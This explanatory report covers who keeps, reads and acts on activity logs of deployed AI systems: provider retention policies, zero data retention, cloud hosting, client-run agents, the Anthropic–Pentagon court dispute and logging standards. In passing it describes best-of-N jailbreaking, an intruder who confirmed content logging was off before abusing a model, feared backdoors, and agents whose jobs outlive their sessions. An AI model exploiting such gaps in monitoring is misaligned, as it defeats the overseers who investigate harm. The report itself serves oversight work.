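# Activity logs of AI systems that run on client infrastructure: who keeps them, who may read them, and who must report

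## What activity logs are and who can hold them

An activity log of an AI system is a time-ordered record of what the system received, produced and did. Most organisations that use advanced AI rent a model from the company that developed it, often through a third company's data centres. As a result, several firms may each hold part of the log, or no firm may have kept one. Anyone investigating whether an employee, an intruder or the software itself caused damage has to know which firm kept which part.

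That question became a commercial dispute in 2026. Many large firms had contracts under which AI developers deleted their prompts once the model had answered. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 9, ended that arrangement for most business users of the company's most capable Claude models and requires 30 days of storage instead. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that OpenAI said in August it expected to serve its own most advanced models to businesses safely without keeping their data. Anthropic then announced a design in which the client stores the log and Anthropic's software searches it for misuse.

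### The parties and what they want

The provider is the company that develops the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The client is the organisation that uses the model in its work; EU law calls it the deployer, and vendors call it the customer. A cloud host may run the model for the client in the host's data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this for Claude and OpenAI's models through its Amazon Bedrock service. End users are the people who type the requests, whether they work for the client or buy from it. Regulators are the public authorities that supervise the client, the provider or both.

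A provider wants a log mainly for cross-request detection, which means finding misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each variation may look like a harmless oddity, and only a person or program that can compare all of them can detect the attack.

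The cloud host enforces both its own terms and the provider's. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS may email a client to ask about its activity, and may suspend access if the client doesn't reply.

Clients want a full record for their own investigations, but they want as few outsiders as possible to be able to read it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many clients work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Letting another firm hold their data also creates work for clients, however secure that firm is, because they have to notify their own customers and amend contracts.

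End users have the least say. They presumably want privacy, and sometimes proof of what a system told them, but they are not party to the contract that determines whether they get either. OpenAI makes clients with special retention terms responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. A regulator wants to reconstruct an event and check that the firm it supervises was in control, and it generally has to ask someone else for the record. The providers' announcements mention regulators mostly as a reason why banks hesitate to let outsiders hold data, which is weak evidence of what regulators would want kept.

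### What a log contains

Content is the prompts, responses and files. Metadata is information about them, such as the time, the account and the model version. AWS records the two separately. The sample entry for a model call in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes the access key identifier, user name, network address, time, model and request number, but none of the prompt. When the model streams its answer, a second entry adds the amount of text, which in one sample is 18,694 tokens (word fragments) in and 356 out. An investigator could infer from those figures that someone submitted a long document and got a short reply, but not whether the document was source code or payroll data.

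AWS records this metadata by default for ordinary model calls, but the client has to turn on recording for calls to agents that AWS runs. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the content log contains the full request and response, is stored in the client's own account, and is off until the client turns it on. The feature covers calls through only one of Bedrock's network entry points, so it does not log the content of calls through any other, whatever the client's settings.

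Agents add another kind of record. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files or operate a browser. The model only produces text, including tool calls, which are requests to run a command. Other software runs the command and sends the result back in the next prompt. A content log therefore contains the command and the reported result, while the direct traces, such as changed files and opened connections, exist only on the machine where the command ran. With many of Anthropic's tools, that machine belongs to the client. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, commands and file edits run in the client's environment, and when an agent operates a computer, its screenshots are taken there too. Anthropic also offers to run code in its own containers, in which case it keeps the data for up to 30 days.

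Safety classifiers, which are programs that score a prompt or response for a type of harm and a level of confidence, also produce records. One of AWS's sample records amounts to "violence, high, blocked" and omits the text that triggered it. OpenAI counts classifier outputs as metadata derived from content. That category is reasonable, but the outputs can still reveal something about what a firm was writing, as when a pharmaceutical firm's traffic scores high for biological weapons.

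A final record shows who has read the log. Anthropic says that its staff cannot read retained conversations by default, but that a small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as a safety flag. It says every such access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or modify. Eligible clients can also add access logs of their own, while other clients have to rely on Anthropic's account of who read their conversations.

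### Custody, reading, analysis and action

People who ask "who has the logs?" usually mean one of four powers, which the 2026 designs assign to different parties.

Custody is physical and cryptographic control of the log. Different firms can hold these two kinds of control, since one can own the disks and another the encryption key. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an option in which content is stored on OpenAI's infrastructure and only the client controls the keys. Similarly, a bank that keeps its logs "in its own environment" at Amazon stores them on Amazon's disks, but it has custody because it controls the keys and the access rules.

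Permission to read means that a person may open the content. Automatic analysis requires only software that can process the text and raise an alert, and both providers' new designs rely on this distinction. In Anthropic's design, the alert goes to the client, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the client must now staff the queue of alerts. Without that staff, a client monitors little, even if it has custody of the logs and full permission to read them.

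An industry body that Anthropic quotes lists what its member banks wanted settled: who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look. The list leaves out who can suspend an account, withdraw a key or stop a running system, which arguably deserves as much attention. In OpenAI's design, the company's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, and they can use this information to decide on enforcement. A client could therefore lose access because of text that OpenAI's staff have never read, and it may have to show them that text to appeal.

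On Bedrock, AWS runs the models in accounts that, according to AWS, the model providers cannot access. For Anthropic's Fable models, the generally available members of its most capable class, AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps all prompts and responses for up to 30 days and carries out the human review that Anthropic requires as a condition of access. Anthropic receives none of the content. AWS's documents differ on what its staff may review. *Data retention* allows them to review any request, but *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits them to traffic that a classifier has flagged. A client concerned about the difference would want AWS to confirm in writing which rule applies.

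These terms change quickly, and permission to read clients' prompts passed from one company to another within months. When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS required clients to accept a setting that let it share their prompts with the provider. AWS now labels that setting legacy and says it shares no content with providers.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing a request, with stated exceptions. Anthropic specifies that it does not store them "at rest" (in lasting storage) after returning the response to the client. With or without ZDR, both OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train models on a business client's data unless the client agrees.

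The arrangement is less strict than its name suggests. A model must hold a prompt in memory to answer it, and providers also keep an intermediate form of long prompts for a while so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. Anthropic holds this cache in memory until it expires. OpenAI may encrypt it and keep it in storage on the machine that runs the model for at most 24 hours.

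Classifiers also still work under ZDR, since they can score a request as it passes through. According to OpenAI's account of its existing safeguards, however, they cannot examine more than one interaction at a time, and the dispute is about this limit. Providers may keep the scores longer than the text. Anthropic keeps classifier results for ZDR clients to enforce its usage policy. ZDR also doesn't cover account details, billing records or usage statistics, because OpenAI's version excludes only customer content from retention.

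Providers also make exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR) for legal reasons and misuse. OpenAI retains images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting, even for ZDR clients. Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of any flagged session for up to two years. The sessions an investigator would most want to see are therefore the most likely to be kept, provided that a classifier flagged them at the time.

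A client can also lose ZDR coverage for some of its data without noticing. Anthropic's interface lets ZDR clients use features that need storage, such as uploaded files or batches of requests, but the ordinary retention rules apply to that data. Anthropic also warns that a client's ZDR arrangement does not cover developers who sign in to Anthropic's coding agent with personal accounts.

A promise of zero data retention (ZDR) covers only the company that makes it. A cloud host has its own retention setting, and the client can still record everything. Even if the provider keeps nothing, the cloud host or the client may still hold a log.

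### A stolen key at a bank

Suppose a bank's developers use a coding agent that runs on their machines and sends requests to a frontier model at a cloud host. Each request carries an access key, a secret credential that identifies the bank's account to the host. If someone copies the key from a badly secured server and uses it to send requests from their own computer, those requests will look to the host like the bank's.

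The AI Incident Database's *Incident 898* collects reports, beginning in 2024, of attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach Claude and Bedrock and then sold that access. This reportedly cost victims up to $100,000 a day. In a case that the security firm Sysdig investigated, the intruder moved through 19 AWS accounts. Expert Insights' *Hackers Exploit AWS Identity Controls to Hijack AI Tools and GPU Resources* reports that the intruder turned to Bedrock after confirming that the content log was off.

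On a host that works as AWS does, the evidence would be spread roughly like this:

| Evidence | If the model requires 30-day retention | Under zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Key, network address, time and model of each call | The bank, in its cloud account | The bank, in its cloud account |
| Text of the thief's prompts and the model's answers | The cloud host; also the bank, if its content log was on | The bank, if its content log was on; otherwise only the thief |
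| Commands that the bank's own agent ran | The bank, on its developers' machines | The bank, on its developers' machines |
| Commands that the thief's software ran | The thief | The thief |
| Classifier results | The cloud host | Possibly the cloud host, without the text |
| Record of who read the stored prompts | The cloud host, if it keeps one | No one, as the host has nothing to read |

The bank can look for signs of credential theft in its own metadata. A call that matches no session on any developer's machine is probably the thief's. Anthropic argues that the theft of clients' credentials is hard to detect without monitoring traffic, which seems right, but some of that monitoring can be done without reading content. AWS sells a service that searches the metadata for suspicious patterns, such as a user who logs in from a new location and then removes safety filters.

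AWS applies both the retention setting and the content log separately in each region (a group of data centres in one area). If the bank turned on its content log in only one region, a thief who moves to another leaves metadata there but no text. AWS's example of such an intrusion follows this pattern, with failed operations in one American region and unusual Bedrock calls from another. AWS would refuse the thief's calls to a Fable model in any region where the bank has not accepted retention. But the thief could still call an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, whose prompts AWS does not retain under any setting.

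The table does not include the provider, whose model wrote whatever the thief asked for. AWS does not send the provider the prompts or the answers. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to share classifier statistics with providers, from which Anthropic might have learned that something was wrong at some client. To learn what the thief had asked for, Anthropic would have needed the bank's help, and the bank would have needed to have its content log turned on.

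## Establishing who can see and stop a deployed system

In the stolen-key case, what each company could see depended on who ran the model and who ran the commands. Visibility and control also depend on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the provider's help, so a provider that hands over a copy loses most of its power to monitor or stop the model's use.

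The table lists forms of deployment in order of how much control the provider has, from most to least. "Effects" are changes an AI system makes through its tools, such as deleted files or sent emails.

| Form of deployment | Who holds the weights | Who can see prompts | Who sees the effects | Who can update, restrict or switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Provider | Client and provider | Whoever runs the tools, usually the client | Provider can do all three; client can stop sending requests |
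| Model served by a cloud host | Provider and host | Client and host; on Amazon Bedrock, AWS says the provider cannot | Whoever runs the tools, usually the client | Provider sets conditions and supplies new models; host can cut off access; client can stop sending requests |
| Remote model, agent on the client's machines | Provider, and the host if there is one | Client, and whichever company serves the model | Client | Provider or host can stop answering; only the client can stop commands that are already running |
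| Client's premises or a disconnected network | Client or its contractor, as well as the provider | Client and its contractor | Client | Client can restrict, replace or switch off; provider can only supply or withhold new models |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the tools | Whoever runs the model; the provider cannot recall copies |

These are defaults, and a contract can change them. OpenAI, for instance, says that it monitors its models on a classified government network.

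### The provider's own API

A client's software sends requests to a model through an API (application programming interface). When the provider runs the API itself, every request passes through the provider's software, which can score, refuse or store it. The provider can also replace the model or close the client's account. Anthropic says that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it shut down party-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to use Claude. Both actions required Anthropic to know something about who its users were or what they were asking for.

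The provider sees effects directly only when it also runs the tools, as in Anthropic's containers.

A client can stop using a model just as quickly, whichever company serves it. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration announced it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform, and that the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools. A firewall only stops an organisation's own staff, so the client would also have to cancel a stolen key to stop a thief from using it elsewhere.

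### Models served by a cloud host

Even when a cloud host runs a model, the provider decides whether the host may offer it and on what conditions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Claude models subject to the 30-day retention rule and states that the policies "follow the model" onto every cloud.

The platform determines where prompts are stored. It also determines which company operates the safeguards, at least for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring of logs that the client stores. The table combines Anthropic's retention terms with Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, which covers the launch of that monitoring.

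| Platform | Where retained prompts sit | Where the client sets retention | Who operates Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, direct | With Anthropic | Each workspace | Anthropic, by implication |
| Claude Platform on AWS | With Anthropic | Each workspace | Anthropic, by implication |
| Amazon Bedrock | In AWS | AWS settings | AWS |
| Google Cloud | In Google Cloud | Google Cloud settings | Google, where it manages the deployment |
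| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic does not state this | Each Azure subscription | Promised, but not available at launch |

The two AWS rows are easy to confuse. Both cover clients who get Claude through AWS, but Anthropic handles the retained prompts in one case and they stay with AWS in the other. An investigator therefore can't tell which company to call from a supplier register that lists only "Claude, via AWS".

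Clients have the most to find out on Foundry, because they would need Microsoft or Anthropic to confirm in writing where the retained prompts are. A client with zero data retention on Foundry must also create a separate Azure subscription for the covered models, so its records of AI use will be in at least two places.

It is also unclear who decides to cut off a client's access. Anthropic is offering to let some clients use the covered Fable models without retention until they move to the new monitoring. It says that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic under this arrangement, and that it may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. Since Anthropic receives no content from Bedrock, presumably AWS runs the classifiers there and acts on the results under conditions that Anthropic sets. A client would benefit from asking in advance which company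 can suspend its access and which can reverse the suspension.

### Agents that act on the client's machines

When a remote model directs an agent on the client's machines, the provider or the cloud host sees the tool call the model requests, but only the client sees what the call changed.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up space on a server. The model replies with a request to run a script called "cleanup". Software on the client's machine runs the script and sends back the word "finished". The provider now has the engineer's request, the name of the script and the report that it finished. If the script deleted the company's backups, the evidence is on the server. The provider could have guessed at the danger only if the agent had opened the file before running it, which would have put the script's contents in the conversation.

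Even the reported result may mislead. The client's software may shorten a long output before sending it back, or an engineer may edit the command before approving it. If the session ends after the last command, the provider never receives that command's result, because no later request carries it. An agent can also set up a scheduled job that keeps running for months after the conversation ends.

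The client's view is also incomplete. It can see that a program deleted the backups, but without a content log it may not know whether the engineer asked for that or the model did it without being asked. An investigator needs both the client's record of actions and the content log, matched by time and a shared identifier.

In an attack, the evidence is split among even more parties. Help Net Security describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an agent targeted roughly 50 organisations, passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Here the company serving the model may hold the instructions, while the attacker's machines hold the credentials and the victims have the traces of the break-in. The victims may have no contract with that company and no obvious way to learn that a model was involved.

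The ability to stop an agent is also split between the provider and the client. If the provider stops answering, the agent cannot get its next instruction, but a command it has already started will keep running. The client can end the process, remove the agent's permissions or disconnect the machine. Either kind of stop can do damage, for instance if the agent was halfway through moving records between databases. It seems sensible for a client to decide beforehand who will check unfinished work after an emergency stop.

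Who sees an agent's prompts can depend on which credentials the agent uses. When a developer connects Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to Anthropic's API, it follows the retention setting of an Anthropic workspace. With Bedrock or Google Cloud credentials, it follows the cloud's setting, and Anthropic says that the retained data stays with the cloud host. Two developers could therefore run the same program and leave their prompts with different companies, so an inventory of agents has to record which credentials each one uses.

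### Client premises and classified networks

A client can also run the model on its own premises, or on a network with no outside connection. The provider then cannot see the system's activity live unless the client gives it access. The supplier may still have some control through the software. For example, it can build in a licence that expires, which eventually stops the system, or a function that reports usage figures whenever a connection exists. A client that wants full control would need to ask about both before installation and test the system with its outside connection removed.

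The best public evidence on disconnected deployment comes from classified networks in the United States, because a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Pentagon) forced both sides to describe their arrangement in court. Since March 2025 the Department had used Claude Gov, versions of Claude made for national-security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions. The Department then designated it a supply chain risk, which excludes a company from sensitive military purchasing.

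The Department first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a running system. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with the company, wrote in a March memorandum that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He described the model as a black box that might contain backdoors. In a later declaration he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off.

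Anthropic (2026) wrote in its appeal brief that it has no ongoing access to models once the Department has deployed them. It said it cannot operate or read any classifier or other monitoring system in that deployment, enforce its usage policy, or directly see how the Department uses the model. It said it can influence the model's operation only before deployment.

Judge Rita Lin accepted this account in August, finding that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence. According to her order, a deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Department and outside cloud companies test before they approve it for use. A monitoring tool creates a limited safety record by giving prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block anything.

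By then the government had changed its argument. Its lawyers told Judge Lin that Anthropic's real-time access was not the Department's "true concern", and that the danger was that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a future version of Claude. Testing gives some protection against that. The judge observed that the Department had not explained why its tests would be inadequate, but she accepted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model.

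A second court gave more weight to what a provider can do before delivery. The federal appeals court in Washington, reviewing a parallel designation under another procurement law, asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after handing them over. The law firm Jones Walker predicted that the technical case for the designation would fail if this court read the evidence as Judge Lin had, but the court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon on September 25. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic by its own account builds restrictions into Claude, and that the Department "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate the design to block authorised work. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had said at the hearing that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according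 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

The majority's reported reasoning is compatible with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see or stop a deployed model, because the majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model before deployment and that stay in the weights wherever they run. The lack of remote access may also matter to clients. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. If training causes a similar refusal on a disconnected network, Anthropic cannot correct it remotely, and the client has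 to wait for a new model or use another one.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud, with safety systems that OpenAI operates and classifiers it can update. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are to be "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify independently that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. It also criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies in national-security work.

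That criticism fits what Anthropic told the courts about itself. Both companies had a motive for describing their positions as they did. OpenAI was defending a new contract against public criticism, and Anthropic needed to show that it could not sabotage a military system. OpenAI's account rests on a company announcement. Anthropic's has better support, because an opponent with strong reason to refute it failed to do so.

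Readers also cannot judge the claim from the announcement, because OpenAI does not specify whether its cleared staff can read prompts or only classifier results, who stores those results, or whether the classifiers can block a request. If the classifiers can block requests, OpenAI has something close to the veto that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said his other vendors would never have. If they only record results, the main difference from Claude Gov may be that OpenAI can read those results.

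Google appears to have accepted less control than OpenAI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through a source that Google had agreed to "all lawful use" of its Gemini model, which the Pentagon can now use in classified settings. The reported terms, quoted by 9to5Google, require Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request and give it no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Under such terms, a filter in Google's software enforces the government's choices. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the agreement's limits on use as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

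So the word "classified" doesn't establish who can see or stop a system. If these accounts are right, one provider can no longer observe the model it handed over, another monitors its model through classifiers and cleared staff, and a third supplies filters that the client can have changed.

### Open weights

A provider that publishes a model's weights lets anyone download and run them. It usually doesn't know who is running the model, and it doesn't receive the prompts sent to copies on other people's machines. It can publish an improved version or a warning, but it can't make anyone install the new version or read the warning. If the model was trained to refuse some requests, anyone who has the weights can weaken those refusals with further training.

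Whoever runs the model therefore decides whether to keep an activity log. A bank can benefit from this, because it can log everything without showing the log to anyone. But a criminal running the same weights can choose not to keep a log. The thief who stole the bank's key would have left metadata at the cloud host. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computer instead, no provider or host would have had a log, and investigators would have had only the effects to work from.

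Many organisations will not want to run a large open-weight model themselves, though. If a cloud host runs it for them, the host can see the prompts and cut off access, just as it can with a proprietary model, but the model's provider is not involved.

### Whether a contract can replace control

A provider that cannot watch or stop its system can still write rules into the contract. Anthropic relied on its usage policy for this on classified networks, and Judge Lin described the policy there as a "purely contractual limit". One could argue that such a limit is enough, and even that this is the right arrangement.

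Part of the argument is about who has the right to decide. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic accepts much of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital or a court that uses AI, since each answers to the public in ways that a software supplier does not.

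Security is another reason against giving a provider live access. An intruder or a disloyal employee of the provider might use any channel through which the provider can watch or disable a system. Michael's original fear would have been reasonable if Anthropic had had live access, but it was unfounded because Anthropic had no connection to the system.

The client also has its own legal duties. OpenAI's contract refers to the Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes, which bind the government whether or not OpenAI monitors it. The law may sometimes require the client to deny the provider access, for example to classified documents that the provider's staff are not cleared to read.

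These are good reasons for giving the client control, but they don't establish that the contract will limit what the client does. A party can't enforce a contract until it discovers a breach, and Anthropic had no technical means of discovering one. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government violated the terms, but it too would first have to discover the violation. Termination would also have less effect on a disconnected network, where the client already has the weights. After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to phase out Claude, and Anthropic could not have switched the deployed models off any sooner.

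Contract wording can make a breach hard to identify, even for someone who can see everything the system does. OpenAI's agreement permits "all lawful purposes" and prohibits using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Department writes that policy itself. OpenAI argues that the contract locks in today's standards, so later changes will not loosen the limits. The passages it has published give a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere they refer only to "applicable law", without a date.

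A provider could ask the client what it is doing, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the client may hold the question against the provider. An Anthropic executive once asked a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei assured the Department that the company had no objection, and the government identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. In his memorandum, Michael nevertheless cited the question as a reason to consider the company a greater risk. He also objected to a proposal, as he described it, that the Department telephone Anthropic in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic would have learned about sensitive uses from such calls, and for that reason the Department saw them as giving the company an "approval role" in its operations.

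On this evidence, a contract can settle who is responsible, but it is a poor substitute for control when only the client can tell whether it has complied. A contract would work better if someone independent of the client's operational staff could check. The risk scores on Claude Gov might allow this, because an inspector with the right clearance could examine them without giving Anthropic any access. OpenAI's cleared researchers might do something similar if they can see enough of how the system is used and can report their findings to someone with the power to act.

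Without such a check, the provider can only refuse to supply the next model, which gives it less influence when competitors will accept the client's terms. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, although retraining the people who rely on the old model takes much longer.

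## Choosing which events to record

Whoever controls the machines an agent runs on decides most of what goes into its log. One way to judge a log is by whether a stranger could reconstruct a task from it. Investigators are often strangers, since they may work for an insurer or a regulator, and the engineer who assigned the task may have left the company.

### What a stranger would need

In the previous section, an engineer asked an agent to free up space on a server and lost the company's backups. The log should record the agent and its version, the exact model version, and the name of the person who authorised the task. An access key is a poor substitute for a name, because if ten engineers' agents share one key, the log shows only that someone at the company authorised the task. The log should also include the agent's instructions, both the engineer's request and any standing instructions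 that the company's software adds to every conversation.

The investigator needs every model call and tool call in order, including each tool call's arguments and result. Without the arguments, meaning the options and folder names the agent passed to the script, "The agent ran the cleanup script" could describe either a harmless run on a temporary folder or the run that deleted the backups. The result matters because the agent bases its next step on it. If the script reported "finished" after failing, the agent's later mistakes may have been reasonable.

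Many agents ask a person before they run a risky command. For each approval, the log should show who gave it, the exact command they saw and any edits they made. It should also show when a standing rule approved the command automatically. Errors and stops belong in the log too, because a job stopped halfway leaves different damage from one that finished.

Even a complete log of what an agent did may not explain why the model chose to do it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that designers can make agents record their activities automatically, which arguably makes the agents' actions easier to follow than a human agent's. It also describes current agents as black boxes.

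### The 2024 proposal and later work

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for keeping such records. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. Agent-building software already logged some actions, and other industries had long kept logs, so the paper's contribution was to combine logging with two other measures and examine who could carry them out.

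One of those measures is the agent identifier, a label on an agent's output, such as a line in its request to a bank's website. The label lets the recipient see that an agent is involved, and perhaps which one. An attached "agent card" can also list who built the agent, who is using it, which tools it can reach and what its goal is.

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and can block it. This doesn't require a stored log, and Chan and colleagues noted that some cloud companies already offered customers no-logging terms on condition of such monitoring. But a monitor catches only what it can recognise at the time. Activity logs let people trace a harm afterwards and notice kinds of behaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

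The paper recommends more detailed logs for riskier uses and suggests that both the company running the agent and the tool's owner keep logs. In the backup case, the storage system's log might list the deleted files even if the agent's log contained only "finished".

The proposal mostly assumes that a "deployer" runs the agent for its users and can see all its inputs and outputs. This assumption fits the coding agents of 2026 less well, because a cloud host may see the prompts while only the client sees the effects.

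Chan and colleagues also considered decentralised deployment, in which users download a model and run it themselves. They identified two kinds of company that could still require visibility:

- Companies that rent out computing power could notice very large deployments and ask the user for proof of logging.
- Owners of tools and websites could turn away agents that carry no identifier.

The paper acknowledges the measures' weaknesses. An agent can operate a website as a person would, or use a stolen identity document. A handful of companies dominate rented computing, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If tool owners accept only agents from approved companies, users may have to tolerate those companies' excessive logging. The paper therefore favours exploring voluntary standards and free software for identifiers, and it doesn't call for immediate adoption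 of the measures.

The computing route would also miss a criminal who runs one model on one machine. In that case, the tool owner's log looks like the better source of evidence, because it records what reached the tool whether or not the visitor identified itself as an agent.

Later work has mostly tried to make these ideas practical. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommended that governments support standards for identifiers that show which developer is accountable. It also noted that researchers had preserved privacy by studying agents on test tasks, and that technical solutions might allow monitoring of agents in real use.

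Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants in total for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found that agent identifiers were still neither standardised nor mature two years after the original proposal. They cite one proposal to extend OAuth 2.0, a standard way of granting software permission to act, with credentials specific to each agent. Such credentials could solve the problem of the ten engineers who share a key.

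NIST's workshop participants also reported trouble with logging across distributed infrastructure, where each component keeps its own records. Support for this is fairly thin, only workshop remarks and a few papers, but it matches the stolen-key case, where the evidence was divided.

### Linking the records of one task

*Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is the closest thing to a common format for these records. It comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. The basic record in OpenTelemetry is the span, which describes one operation with a start and an end. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of its trace (the whole task) and the identifier of its parent (the operation that started it).

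In the backup task, the top span covers the agent's whole run. It contains, in order, a model call that returns a request to run the script, a span for running the script, and a second model call that receives the word "finished". All of them share the same trace identifier. The request to run the script also has its own identifier, which the script's span repeats, so the investigator can match what the model requested with what the machine did.

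If the agent starts a second agent, its software has to pass the trace identifier along. Otherwise the second agent's work looks like an unrelated task. Matching the two agents' records by time instead is unreliable, because clocks on different machines can differ by more than the time between two steps.

The table compares what the investigator needs with OpenTelemetry's April 2026 text, including its companion document on model and tool calls, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

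| What the investigator needs | OpenTelemetry field | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Person who authorised the task | None among the agent fields | No |
| Agent and version | Agent identifier, name and version | Yes, when available |
| Model version | Model requested and model that answered | Yes, when available |
| Instructions, prompts and answers | System instructions, input and output messages | No |
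| Tool used | Tool name and call identifier | Yes, when available |
| Tool arguments and result | Call arguments and call result | No |
| Human approval | None | No |
| Errors | Error type | Yes |
| Stop by a person | None specific to this | No |

The format has separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response, because the two can differ. In OpenTelemetry's example, the client requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". The provider field is less reliable because the software fills it in from the information available to it, and a host may be passing requests to another company's model.

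Some gaps are easy to overlook. OpenTelemetry defines a tool's result as what it returns after a successful run, so if a script deletes half the backups and then crashes, the log may contain an error type and none of the script's output. The format has a field for why the model stopped writing, but that field doesn't show whether a person stopped the agent. Automatic recording can also miss tools that a company wrote itself, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for them by hand. A missing span is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't use a tool.

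Many companies keep only a sample of their traces, which is fine for measuring speed but could discard the trace of the one task an investigator needs. A client that wants evidence would have to turn sampling off for agents and add its own fields for authorisation, approvals and stops.

The format may change. Its status was "Development" in April, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* reports that the generative-AI conventions have since gone to a separate repository. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, they are still labelled "Development" there. In June, the new repository had no published release. It seems sensible to record in each log the format version the software used, so that someone reading it in two years can interpret the fields.

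### Joining the client's log to the provider's

A trace normally covers only the client's side. It can be matched to the records of the provider or cloud host only if both sides store the same identifier for each request. OpenTelemetry recommends that clients record the identifier returned with each response, and AWS's metadata entries include a request identifier. With a shared identifier, either company can ask the other about a specific request without sharing any text. This can help even under zero data retention, because a provider may have kept a classifier result after deleting the prompt.

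Without a shared number, an investigator has to match requests by time, model and length. That may work for a client that sends a few requests an hour, but it becomes guesswork when hundreds of agents run at once.

The client never receives a returned identifier if the connection fails before the answer arrives. To guard against this, the client can send its own identifier with the request, if the provider accepts and stores one. It should log each retry separately, since one step of a task may produce several requests.

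Joining the two logs shows which requests appear in only one of them. A request that appears only in the host's log may have come from a thief, as in the bank example, or from company software that nobody set up to keep a log. If a request appears only in the client's log, it may never have reached the host, or the host's log may be incomplete. A client could test the join on a few ordinary requests before relying on it in an emergency.

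### What the default settings leave out

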